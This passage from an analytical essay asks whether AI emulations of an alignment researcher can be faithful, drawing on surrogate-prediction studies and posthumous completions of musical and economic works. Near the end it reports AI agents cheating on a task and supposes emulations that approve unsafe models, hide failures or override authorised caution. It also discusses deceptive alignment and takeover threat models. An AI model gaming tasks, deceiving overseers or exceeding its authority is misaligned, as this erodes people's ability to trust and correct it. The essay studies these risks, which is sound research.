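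We can't determine how accurately a surrogate predicts a patient's real choice just from how often the surrogate agrees with the patient's own forecast. Suppose there are two options, the patient's forecast is right 70% of the time, and the surrogate agrees with that forecast 67% of the time. The surrogate could then be right about the real choice as rarely as 37% of the time or as often as 97%, depending on how often the surrogate makes the same mistakes as the patient.

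Broström and Johansson have identified the possibility that surrogates are accurate, but the evidence for it would have to come from another kind of study. They accept that some empirical work could help. Their doubts about the patients' answers are more credible in light of the self-prediction studies, since few healthy people have experienced the conditions they have to imagine.

### AI systems that predict a patient's choice

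Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey many people about their characteristics and treatment preferences, then use the results to estimate what a particular patient would most likely want.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first working version of the idea based on machine learning. It used data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used data likely to be in health records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's own partners, with a top score of 70.6%. This is evidence against relying on partners alone, but as with the survey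 simulations, the score has to be compared with how often always guessing the most common answer would have been right.

Language models have reached similar scores. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model, predicted patients' choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy. In another experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. In the later *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note that such scores concern average choices, and that it was still unclear whether models could predict how individuals differ.

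The answers that these systems try to match can also change once people think about them. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make care decisions for them by working through a series of scenarios. Over five rounds, nine revised at least one preference they had given it. One participant lowered the settings for trade-offs involving pain and cost from 5 to 1 after the fourth scenario. Preferences about lifestyle stayed stable, while goals of care and trade-offs varied more. The group was small, but these changes suggest that an agent trained on the first answers would have missed what some people wanted after about an hour of thought.

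*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) criticises predictors that adapt a language model to one patient's digital footprint. If the footprint contains evidence of what the patient wanted, people can read that evidence directly and in context. If it doesn't, the model's plausible output reflects, at best, what similar people want. The same dilemma applies to emulations on new problems, which by definition the record does not answer.

 

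The dilemma is overstated, though, because evidence can be scattered. A thousand of the researcher's comments might each provide almost no evidence about their views on groups of interacting models but still be informative together, and a model could collect them faster than any colleague. Evaluators have to test whether a given model uses this evidence or falls back on what similar people would do.

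*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends personalised predictors partly by arguing that human surrogates are often inaccurate and find the task very stressful. These are good reasons to help struggling families, but they don't show that the prediction is faithful to the patient.

An AI surrogate's predictions are hard to check against real decisions. According to Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, no hospital had deployed an AI surrogate by October 2025, and developers can verify a prediction only if the patient recovers and confirms it. That check is imperfect because patients who recover may be glad of a treatment they would have refused beforehand.

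### What "I would never do that" is worth

Suppose a manager presses the researcher's emulation to meet a deadline, and it approves a model that has failed a safety test. The researcher objects that she would never do that. How much her objection should count against the emulation depends on how often people who would give in also say they never would.

Suppose a woman's colleagues think there is a 30% chance that she would give in to a certain kind of pressure. They ask her, and she says she never would. Suppose also that 95% of people who would hold out say the same. If she has never faced such pressure, perhaps 60% of people who would give in also say it, so her denial lowers the chance only to 21%. If she has faced it several times and remembers what she did, perhaps only 10% of those who would give in still say it, and her denial lowers the chance to 4%.

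Her record has a similar weakness. She may have rejected all 40 failed models she reviewed, but if nobody was pressing her to approve them, those decisions may not predict what she would do under pressure. In the version of Milgram's experiment where volunteers chose the voltage themselves, almost all of them stopped early, and their restraint was a poor guide to what people did under orders.

Most of these studies concern moral or social behaviour, and it isn't clear how far they apply to research judgement. Choosing a proof over an experiment isn't obviously more flattering, so the researcher may have less reason to deceive herself about that choice than about giving to charity. She has also started many projects, so she should predict her first step on a new one better than people predict what they would do in an emergency. But exams and surgical training are closer to research, and people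 still misjudged their own performance in those studies. She is more likely to flatter herself about her standards, for example by saying that she always checks her assumptions or would drop a favourite idea as soon as the evidence contradicted it.

Dunning advises asking what other people would do in the same situation, or having someone who knows a little about the person make the forecast. The builders could ask the researcher how her colleagues would approach the thousand copies, ask the colleagues how she would, and compare both answers with her prediction of her own behaviour. If she and her colleagues disagree about something they have often watched her do, the colleagues may well be right. On a problem unlike anything she has worked on, they could all be as wrong as the psychiatrists who predicted how Milgram's subjects would behave.

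## Unfinished works completed by other hands

Unlike colleagues who predict what the researcher would do, people who finish a dead author's work can't ask whether they are right. They also have to produce the work itself instead of a forecast. Audiences and scholars then judge how faithful it is without the author's own version to compare it with. Occasionally one of the author's drafts turns up later, and part of the completion can be checked against it.

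### Mozart's Requiem

When Mozart died in December 1791, he had finished only the first movement of his Requiem. For most of the movements that followed, he had written the voice parts and the bass line, with occasional ideas for the orchestra. His draft of the Lacrimosa stops after eight bars, and nothing in his hand survives for the Sanctus, Benedictus or Agnus Dei. His widow, Constanze, needed a complete score to collect the rest of the fee. The composer Joseph Eybler began one but gave up, and Franz Xaver Süssmayr took over.

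Süssmayr knew more about Mozart's plans than most people who complete a work know about its author's. In an 1800 letter to a publisher, *Franz Xaver Süßmayr an Breitkopf & Härtel in Leipzig*, he wrote that he had often played and sung through the existing parts with Mozart, who had explained the reasons for his orchestration. He said that he had finished the Lacrimosa and composed the Sanctus, Benedictus and Agnus Dei entirely by himself. He claimed only a modest standard for his work, hoping that experts would find a few traces of Mozart's teaching in it. He had made a much bolder claim eight years earlier, when he delivered a score in which, according to *Communio* (2022), he imitated Mozart's handwriting and forged his signature on the front page.

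Süssmayr and Constanze disagreed about what Mozart had wanted. The Requiem ends by repeating the fugue from its second movement. In a letter of 1799, quoted in *Lacrymosa* (2025), Constanze says that the dying Mozart asked Süssmayr to repeat it. Süssmayr says in his own letter that he took the liberty of repeating it to make the work more uniform. Constanze stood to gain financially if more of the Requiem counted as Mozart's, so her account may be less reliable.

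In the 1960s musicologists discovered a sketch by Mozart for a fugue on the word "Amen". Its theme is the Requiem's main theme upside down, and the same page contains a sketch for another movement of the Requiem. The fugue would fit at the end of the Lacrimosa, where Süssmayr wrote only a short cadence. The scholar H. C. Robbins Landon thought the sketch might belong to a different mass, but the evidence for the Requiem seems stronger.

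If the fugue belongs there, Süssmayr missed a whole section that Mozart had planned. But Bärenreiter, which publishes Michael Ostrzyga's completion, notes that Mozart might have dropped the fugue when he wrote out the final score, so Ostrzyga lets performers decide whether to include it. Robert Levin composed a full fugue from the sketch. Pierre-Henri Dutron left it out, and Gramophone's review, *MOZART Requiem (René Jacobs)*, praised his version.

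Experts still disagree about how much of Süssmayr's work to keep. Levin tried to revise as little as possible, according to Chicago Chorale's *Mozart's Requiem, completed by Robert Levin*. The critic in Gramophone's *Mozart Requiem* finds some of Levin's changes arbitrary and thinks a lightly corrected Süssmayr is still the best option. Only Richard Maunder wants to cut both the Sanctus and the Benedictus (*Sanctus—Osanna*, 2022), but even he accepts that Süssmayr had a Mozart sketch for the Agnus Dei (*Agnus Dei*, 2022).

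Many of these arguments assume that the good passages must be Mozart's and the clumsy ones Süssmayr's. Evaluators could easily make the same mistake by crediting the researcher with an emulation's good ideas and blaming the model for its errors. They would then miss cases where the model had improved on her or copied one of her faults.

### Mahler's Tenth Symphony

Mahler left far more of his Tenth Symphony than Mozart left of the Requiem's last movements. When he stopped work in 1910, he had a continuous draft of all five movements. The first was nearly ready to perform, but much of the rest lacked orchestration, and some passages had little more than a melody.

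Deryck Cooke, a musicologist at the BBC, orchestrated Mahler's draft of his Tenth Symphony and filled in missing harmonies and accompanying lines. He called the result a performing version of the draft, not a completion of the symphony, and accepted that Mahler would have revised many details and perhaps added or cut whole passages. The published score prints Mahler's draft beneath Cooke's orchestration, so readers can see what Cooke added.

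Cooke's first version, which the BBC broadcast in 1960, had gaps. More of Mahler's manuscript pages then became available, and Cooke used them to fill the gaps for the full premiere in 1964. Mahler's widow, Alma, had forbidden further performances after the broadcast but changed her mind when she heard a recording. Other musicians were never persuaded, and Leonard Bernstein conducted only the first movement.

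Joseph Wheeler, a civil servant, had begun his own version without knowing about Cooke's. Both men worked from Mahler's draft, so their versions have the same melodies in the same order, but they sound different because Mahler had left so much of the orchestration unfinished.

### Marx's *Capital*

Karl Marx published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867 and left the others in manuscript. His friend Friedrich Engels published the second volume two years after Marx's death and the third in 1894, mainly from a draft of 1864–65. In the preface to the third volume, Engels said that he had limited his editing to the essential and had bracketed and initialed the passages where he went beyond editing.

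Most readers could not check this until 1992, when Marx's draft appeared in the complete edition of Marx and Engels's works. In *Engels' Edition of the Third Volume of Capital and Marx's Original Manuscript*, Heinrich (1996) compared the draft with Engels's edition and found unmarked changes on practically every page. Engels divided Marx's seven chapters into 52 and increased the number of headings from 34 to 92.

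Some of Engels's shortest changes to Marx's manuscript had the largest effects. Marx wrote that an analysis of the credit system lay beyond his plan. Engels changed this to "an exhaustive analysis", which implies that a less thorough one belonged in the book, and he turned Marx's notes on credit into eleven chapters. Where Marx said that a closer study of the overproduction of capital belonged to a different investigation, Engels wrote that it would follow later. He also moved a bracketed remark about poverty as the ultimate cause of crises into the main text, and people have often quoted it since as proof that Marx held a particular theory of crises.

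Elsewhere, Engels told readers that a fragment had a gap. In 1985, two Soviet scholars showed that two other fragments, which he had printed separately, fill that gap exactly.

Heinrich concludes that the book Engels edited from Marx's draft is not the third volume of *Capital*. He adds that editors in the 1890s had more freedom than they do now, and that Engels wanted to give the workers' movement a book it could use. But he doesn't accept the draft as the third volume either, because Marx was nowhere near solving all of its problems. The headings and smooth transitions Engels added made an unfinished investigation look like a nearly finished theory.

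In *"Capital" after MEGA* (2016), Heinrich explains that in the 1870s Marx himself questioned the 1864–65 draft's conclusions about crises and the falling rate of profit. So even if Engels had printed the draft word for word, he would have presented views that Marx had come to doubt.

### Beethoven's Tenth Symphony

Beethoven left only scattered sketches for a Tenth Symphony. In 1988 the musicologist Barry Cooper used them to construct a first movement. Deutsche Telekom later paid a team to go further with AI, and an orchestra in Bonn performed two movements in October 2021. Elgammal (2021), who led the AI side of the project, describes the aim in *How a team of musicologists and computer scientists completed Beethoven's unfinished 10th Symphony* as "something that Beethoven himself might have written".

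People had to make many decisions before any model could start. *Beethoven X* (Gotham, Song and colleagues, 2022), the team's own paper, describes an early page on which Beethoven planned in words and wrote "or" three times. Nobody can tell which of its ideas he meant for the Ninth, for the Tenth or for something else. In another sketch, some notes have stems but no clear heads. A literal transcription would probably have an E flat at one point, but the team chose a D because it fits a pattern found elsewhere in his late music. They also used a hymn tune as a theme, although Beethoven had written down only its title.

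The team used music that Beethoven wrote or could have known to train separate models to extend melodies, harmonise them, join passages and assign notes to instruments. The final score had to consist entirely of generated material, but the composer Walter Werzowa could use as little as one bar at a time and ask for new versions as often as he liked. Carey reports in *Beethoven's Unfinished 10th Symphony Brought to Life by Artificial Intelligence* that Werzowa had hundreds of options to choose from. The symphony therefore depends heavily on his idea of Beethoven, as well as on what the models learned.

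At a concert in Bonn in 2019, journalists and Beethoven experts couldn't tell where his phrases ended and the AI's began. When a string quartet played another excerpt a few days later, only people who knew the sketches well could tell. Elgammal took this as a sign of success. But the tests covered only a couple of minutes of music, and the people who passed could have recognised the sketches without noticing any change of style.

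Other judgements were harsh. Cooper heard a short early excerpt and said it did not sound "remotely like a convincing reconstruction" of Beethoven's intentions, according to Manila Bulletin's *AI puts final notes on Beethoven's Tenth Symphony* (2019). Beethoven's biographer Jan Swafford found the finished music uninspired, as *Roll Over, Beethoven* reports. Swafford had warned the magazine that he already knew roughly what he would think, so this was not a blind test.

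A reviewer for La Folia, in *Mostly Symphonies 41. / (Dis)Arrangements 14*, complained that the team had gone straight to Beethoven's Tenth without first making comparisons with finished works, which might have exposed weaknesses. This is a good criticism, because the team could have trained a system without the *Eroica* symphony, given it only the earliest *Eroica* sketches and compared the result with what Beethoven wrote. That comparison isn't possible for the Tenth unless someone finds a fuller draft.

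### Applying the completers' standards to the researcher

The most basic standard in these cases is agreement with the surviving material. Cooke could apply this standard throughout a symphony. On a new problem, the researcher's emulation has no draft to agree with, so its position is closer to Süssmayr's when he wrote the Sanctus.

While she is alive, evaluators can create a test like the Amen sketch on purpose. They could ask her to write a page on how she would approach the thousand copies, and keep it sealed until the emulation has finished. She might well have dropped the plan later, as Mozart might have dropped the fugue. Suppose she keeps to her first plan 60% of the time, so a faithful emulation's work would match the page 60% of the time. Suppose also that an unfaithful emulation's work would match it 20% of the time. An evaluator who was 50% confident that the emulation is faithful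 should then become 75% confident if its work matches the page, and 33% confident if it doesn't.

Completers also try to follow the author's known practice. Carus-Verlag, the publisher of *Requiem (Levin version)*, says that Levin imitated the character, texture, voice leading and structure of Mozart's music. This standard does apply to a new problem, but an imitator can meet it by copying. The Agnus Dei in Süssmayr's completion resembles a passage in one of Mozart's earlier masses. Süssmayr may have had a sketch by Mozart, or he may only have known the earlier mass. Similarly, if the emulation starts with an assumption from one of the researcher's old papers, we can't tell whether it has reasoned as she would or just reused her work.

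Too much consistency can also be a warning sign. Opera Today's *Mozart's Mass in C Minor Completed* (2005) points out that Mozart often found completely surprising solutions, which a completion based on similar scores would miss. Suppose the researcher uses a method new to her in one project out of ten. If her emulation never did so in 30 projects, it would be suspect, because the chance of her never doing so is only about 4% (0.9³⁰).

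A third standard is to mark additions openly. Cooke marked his thoroughly, Engels marked his in some places, and Süssmayr's score hid them. An emulation that writes everything in the researcher's voice resembles Süssmayr's score, because readers can't tell her record from the model's guesses. A better one would label which steps she had taken before, which it had inferred from her habits and which it had no evidence for. Language models may not be able to tell these apart reliably, so builders could also run the same base model without her record. If a step appears in both runs, it probably didn't come from her.

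Engels's edition suggests that these labels need to cover more than new sentences. If the researcher once wrote "maybe copies can be treated as identical?" and her emulation reports that she holds this view, it has turned her question into a conclusion. Labels can also be misleading. In *Rendering*, Luciano Berio filled the gaps in Schubert's sketches for a last symphony with music that is obviously not Schubert's. But Brian Newbould, who made his own version, noticed that Berio sometimes interrupts Schubert mid-phrase where the sketch has no gap.

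Musicians also accept several rival completions of one work. Mozart's Requiem has at least 19, and the New York Philharmonic's *Mozart Requiem Program Notes* (2013) attribute their differences to different opinions about what makes music Mozartean. In *It could be!*, Gotham asks whether a completion has one correct answer or a set of equally credible ones, and what the limits of that set would be. An emulation could similarly offer several plans for the thousand copies, particularly if several person-models fit the researcher's record.

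Agreement among rival completions may be little evidence of faithfulness, as with person-models that share a base model. Many later versions of Mozart's Requiem start from Süssmayr's and keep his Sanctus because of tradition, which doesn't show that Mozart would have written anything like it. Having rival completions is also less of a problem for musicians, since an orchestra can play Levin's version this year and Süssmayr's the next.

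### Where the comparison with music breaks down

Musical style is present in every bar, so a listener can judge a few minutes of a completion by ear, though not always reliably. A researcher's prose is recognisable too, but text that sounds like her doesn't show that she would have done the research it describes. The personalised Turing test has the same limitation.

Unlike Süssmayr's Sanctus, a research result can also be true or false. An experiment can show, for example, that a safety test fails on a thousand copies. Truth can therefore matter more than fidelity for some uses, and the two can conflict. *Capital* is a better comparison here than the symphonies because it makes claims about real economies. If Engels had corrected a mistake in Marx's reasoning without saying so, he would have made the book more accurate but less faithful to Marx.

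For the same reason, two rival results can't always both be accepted. Two endings for the Lacrimosa can both be good, but if one run of the emulation concludes that the safety test works on a thousand copies and another concludes that it doesn't, at least one is wrong, even if the researcher could have reached either conclusion.

The comparison with music does hold in one respect that makes faithful emulation harder, since an author's last work may break with earlier habits. Mahler's Tenth is arguably his most dissonant symphony, and someone working only from the first nine would probably have written something milder. Schubert took a counterpoint lesson a few weeks before he died, and counterpoint exercises are mixed in with the sketches for his last symphony. We know about these changes only because drafts survive. If the researcher had recently begun to doubt her usual definition of safety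 but had told nobody, an emulation consistent with all her papers would be faithful to views she was giving up. Her latest notes, however rough, should therefore count for more than an equal amount of older work.

An emulation may also need to leave a problem unfinished. Heinrich doubts that anyone could have completed *Capital* from what Marx had worked out, and Marx once told Engels that nobody else could publish the manuscript in readable form. If the researcher's ideas don't lead to an answer about the thousand copies, a faithful emulation might produce a few partial results and a list of questions it can't resolve.

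## Faithful enough for which purpose

If the researcher's emulation returns a few partial results about the thousand copies and a list of open questions, that may be enough for someone who wanted to know what she would make of the problem, but it won't be enough for someone who needs a working safety test. Philosophers of science have seen the same difficulty with climate models and laboratory mice, which are good enough for some purposes and useless for others.

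### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that people should ultimately judge a scientific model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, and that it needs to represent its target only as accurately as that purpose requires. She calls a model adequate in an instance if that use achieves the purpose, and adequate in a context if uses of that type are very likely to achieve it. A storm-surge model that correctly predicts the surge from one hurricane is adequate in that instance, but forecasters need one that is very likely to do so each time they use it.

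A context includes the user, the method and the circumstances, and the model has to suit all of them. Even very accurate equations explain nothing to users who can't follow them. Similarly, an emulation of the researcher might be adequate when her closest colleague reads its output but not when a hurried manager does.

The purpose also determines which evidence counts. The most direct test is to use the model in a sample of the situations it is for, but testing a model of radioactive dispersal this way would mean waiting for a reactor breach. Scientists can instead test it on other materials in other places, though success on simple terrain is weak evidence that it will work for a reactor among hills. Similarly, an emulation's score on survey questions is weak evidence that its research would be faithful.

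When it remains unclear whether a model is adequate for one purpose, Parker suggests looking for an easier purpose that is still of interest. Climate modellers who can't show that their predictions are accurate to within a given margin may be able to show that their models reveal real possibilities. Similarly, builders who can't show that an emulation predicts the researcher's conclusion might be able to show that it lists approaches she could plausibly take.

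This way of judging models is harder to apply when a model's makers don't know who will use it. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) makes this objection about scientific data, using a case from microbiome research. The objection also applies to emulations, because one team could build an emulation to suggest experiments and another could later ask it to approve a model for release.

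### Four jobs for an emulated researcher

An emulated alignment researcher could produce ideas that others check, carry out long projects unsupervised, judge other people's work on the original's behalf, or report what the original would think. Each job needs a different kind of match:

| Use | What must match | Harmless errors | Sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas that others check | Her range of approaches and roughly her share of good ideas | Most mistakes, as long as checkers catch them | Enough ideas pass the checks to justify the checkers' time |
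| Long unsupervised work | When she stops, what she refuses to do, what she reports, how much evidence she wants | Slower work, fewer ideas, a different choice between sound methods | Good conduct under pressure, and limits on the damage from one bad step |
| Judging on her behalf | Her thresholds, the flaws she notices, the risks she accepts | Different wording, inability to do the work itself | Agreement with her on borderline cases about as often as she agrees with herself |
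| Reporting her view | Her opinions, including her mistakes and doubts | Inability to do the research | Good predictions of answers she has given in secret |

When others check an emulation's ideas, low fidelity mainly wastes time. If one in 50 of the researcher's ideas works and each takes a day to check, finding a good one takes 50 days on average. An emulation with half her success rate would double that time, but it would make people less safe only if an idea were wrong in a way the checkers also missed.

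Unsupervised work requires a much more faithful emulation, because one bad step can outweigh thousands of good ones. If a project has 10,000 steps and the emulation makes a disastrous mistake once in a million steps, the project has a 1% chance of disaster. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, testers would need about three million steps without a disaster, all of them similar to the real work. Few builders could run such a test, so most would also have to limit what any single step can do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's guarantee about rare events would apply only if one of the builders' models of the person matched her exactly.

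An emulation that judges work will face people who want its approval. Suppose it wrongly passes 3% of flawed safety tests, the same rate as the researcher it emulates. If someone submits 30 slightly different versions of a flawed test and the emulation judges each one afresh, there is a 60% chance that at least one passes. The researcher would probably become suspicious after the third version. Evaluators therefore need to test the emulation on work that people have tuned to win its approval, as well as on ordinary submissions.

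Fidelity is all that matters only when the emulation is used to report the researcher's view. If she would wrongly say that the safety test works on a thousand copies, a report that she would say it fails misstates her view, even though the test does fail.

Builders could save effort by training an emulation only on the traits its job requires. *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (jessicat, 2016) describes ways to do this. For a question with a numerical answer, a model could learn just the average and spread of a person's answers, then draw numbers from a bell curve. If the researcher being emulated gives side projects either one month or a year, with equal probability, that curve would mostly produce lengths she never chooses, and about 12% of them would be negative. A negative length is easy to spot, but a similar error in a research plan could be much harder to notice. jessicat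 considers the safety of the approach unclear, because an AI that does part of a task differently from a human might do that part dangerously.

### The same person, slightly less clever

In their 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed how quickly an imitation loses the original's trustworthiness as it becomes less exact. Yudkowsky began with the appeal of an exact imitation, which is that its work would have only the properties of the person's own work. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as making the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. A system trained to pass the first check could therefore have hidden side effects.

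An inexact imitation may lose this protection, depending on how it differs from the person. Yudkowsky considered three cases:

- **It behaves exactly like Christiano, but with an IQ five points lower.** If people knew for certain that this was the only difference, he thought they would have a pretty good guarantee against hidden extras.
- **Its outputs are numerically close to the person's.** He expected the guarantee to disappear quickly if a clever adversary chose the small differences.
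- **A human judge can't tell it from a human.** This gives no protection against anything a human can't detect.

The third case counts against using the Roadmap's personalised Turing test (level 6a) as a safety standard. Builders would hope for the first case but have little reason to assume it. In Toubia and colleagues' data, the simulated twins were far more willing than real people to accept a risky vaccine, so they differed in their attitude to risk and not only in ability.

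Yudkowsky also argued that imitating a person exactly is harder than outdoing them. A program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku is easier to build than one that plays so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. An imitator needs the person's abilities on top of its own, just as a human needs pencil and paper to imitate a pocket calculator. He concluded that a system able to imitate people exactly would be powerful enough to be dangerous.

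An emulation can also score well on average and still fail disastrously in rare cases. If the researcher halts a project at one step in a hundred, an emulation that never halts anything could still match her on 99% of steps. Over 300 steps, she would have halted the project at least once 95% of the time. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues more generally that training for average performance can fail to control the probability of rare, harmful events. Testers usually look for inputs that trigger such events, but there may be too many possible inputs to search.

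Yudkowsky estimated how hard it could be to expose an imitator that misbehaves on purpose. He imagined a large group of copies sending one another a quadrillion messages, where altering a billion of them could corrupt the result. A hostile imitator's predictions would then differ from an honest one's by about one part in a million. If each sample of real human behaviour were a day of someone's thinking, comparing both imitators with a million samples would shift the odds against the hostile one by a factor of only about 2.7. Reaching a thousand to one would take seven million days, or about 19,000 years of one person's time. Christiano's best guess was that a better method would need only a small, fixed number of samples for each bad predictor, but he called this a tricky mathematical problem that was still unsolved.

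Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible and said his approach doesn't rest on it. He expected imperfect imitations to make mistakes "all over the place". He cared mainly that they not pursue harmful goals, so that being much less capable than the original wouldn't make them dangerous. To ensure this, he would have a smarter overseer inspect how a weaker system reached its decisions, and would search for situations where the system might behave badly. He thought both were hard, and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced the approach was doomed.

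This is a reasonable answer to the objection about exactness, but it gives up much of what made imitation attractive. If safety comes from the overseer, the researcher's good character contributes little to it, and her emulation could be quite unlike her as long as its faults were harmless.

### The safety case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter think imitation provides safety, at least against human extinction. They point out that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept its extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so it very probably wouldn't do this.

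Critics reply that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so we can infer little about what people would do if they could. Many people seek wealth and power, and a good imitation of one of them might keep seeking them with far greater abilities. Defenders answer that people usually gain power gradually and want less of it as they get more, and that a good imitator would do the same. The critics seem right about the evidence. Milgram's volunteers behaved differently once someone was giving orders, and nobody has observed a person with the powers an advanced AI might have. But the criticism doesn't undermine the second premise, since hardly anyone wants everyone to die.

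A small error in the imitation could also matter. David Krueger argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a model trained to reproduce human decisions will probably learn something like human planning, but is unlikely to learn it exactly. For example, a person might plan only a few years ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. Its plans might then include taking control of resources, which would help with almost any goal. Krueger is unsure how serious this problem is, and says such mistakes may be fairly harmless.

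Cohen and Hutter reply that a model smart enough to take over the world should be able to distinguish human plans from unlimited ones. The data contain no examples of people taking over the world to make sure they finish a task. They expect an advanced learner to make any small change to the model that would explain the data better. This argument is convincing for an ideal learner with plenty of data, but less so for a model of one researcher, whose papers may contain very few decisions that would show where her planning stops.

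Cohen and Hutter also discuss deceptive alignment, in which a model contains a planner with its own goal. The planner imitates people during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its goal after release. They argue that such a planner would have no reason to believe in a world that continues after its current prediction. They also argue that its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. "A rock could do that", they write, so training should gradually replace the planner with something simpler. They admit that this last argument depends on the model's design and isn't conclusive.

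Even if they are right, the argument covers only systems that learn purely by imitation. Many of today's simulated people run on commercial chat models, which companies usually also train on ratings and other rewards. The argument also requires very little resemblance to any particular person. An emulation would be a bad copy of the researcher if it approved unsafe models, hid its failures and never stopped when it should, but it might still easily pass as a copy of somebody.

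### When others can check the results

Copying a particular person may seem pointless for work that others can check. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that imitated nobody in particular. They studied how a weak AI model can teach a stronger one, as people might one day have to do with AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days. The Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days, in which their combined work took 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

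Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which it had not seen before. Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training systems and found no statistically significant improvement, though this was a single early trial. Some copies also tried to cheat. On one mathematics task, a copy found that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher.

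In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, and scored each method on public benchmarks. For comparison, 28 people who had published on the same problems submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten, with up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

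Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. But they also ran 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally well. Builders who want a better benchmark score therefore have little reason to emulate a particular researcher. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

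Checks like these can miss damage, however. The study rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but the methods it chose still lowered scores for following instructions on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The methods passed because the test was too small to rule out chance. Someone still has to decide whether less deception is worth a possible loss of that size, because neither benchmark measures that.

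Many questions in alignment research have no benchmark, such as whether a test for deception measures deception in general or only the kind its designers thought of, and whether the thousand-copies problem is well posed. Anthropic says that it deliberately chose a problem unusually suited to automation and that most alignment problems are much less neat. It suggests that the main bottleneck may shift from generating ideas to evaluating them, because many cheap attempts could make up for poor taste. Evaluation could also get harder if AI systems produce an "alien science" that people struggle to verify.

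A source's reliability matters more when the checks on its results are weaker. Suppose reviewers accept every correct result and catch 99% of the wrong ones. If half of a source's results are right, 99% of the accepted ones will be right. For a source that is right 90% of the time, the figure is only slightly higher, at 99.9%. If reviewers catch just 20% of the wrong results, the figures are 56% for the first source and 92% for the second.

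A faithful emulation could in principle be as reliable as the researcher, but only if it matches her in whatever made her reliable. If people trust her because she repeats every experiment, they don't have that reason to trust an emulation that shares her opinions but skips the repetitions.

Her advantage over an ordinary AI model is also smaller than it appears. Colleagues trust her judgement on open questions partly because she has been right about questions that were later settled, and a model that imitates nobody could build the same kind of record. The case for emulating her is stronger when the question is partly about values, such as how much risk to accept to release a model sooner. A model's record of correct answers doesn't show whose values it should apply to such a question, but an organisation can choose to give her the decision.

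### Correct answers the original would never have reached

Suppose the emulation finds a valid proof that the safety test works on a thousand copies, one the researcher would never have found. This is a success if the emulation's job was to produce ideas. If its job was to report her view, it would fail by presenting the proof as her conclusion, but it could still attach the proof as a separate note and state clearly that she would probably have remained undecided.

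Judging on her behalf is a harder case. The emulation might approve a test that she would have rejected, and turn out to be right. If her organisation wanted the best available verdict, it is better off. But if people asked for her judgement because they had agreed to accept her level of caution, the emulation has made a decision nobody authorised. It should have shown her the argument and let her change her own mind.

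In unsupervised work, how the emulation reached the answer matters more than the answer. It may have worked as she does but known more mathematics. Yudkowsky's point about the pocket calculator suggests that this extra ability is normal, since an imitator needs abilities of its own to imitate. Or it may have skipped a safeguard she always uses and been lucky. That would be a serious failure, because it may not be lucky if it skips the safeguard on the next project.

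Wentworth argues for simulating researchers because the result will be about as well aligned as the people imitated. That argument is also weaker when the emulation is more capable than the researcher it imitates. If it finds a proof that she could not have found in any amount of time, something other than her thinking produced it. Reviewers can check the proof without knowing what produced it, but they would need to know before letting the emulation decide, unsupervised, what to do with the proof.
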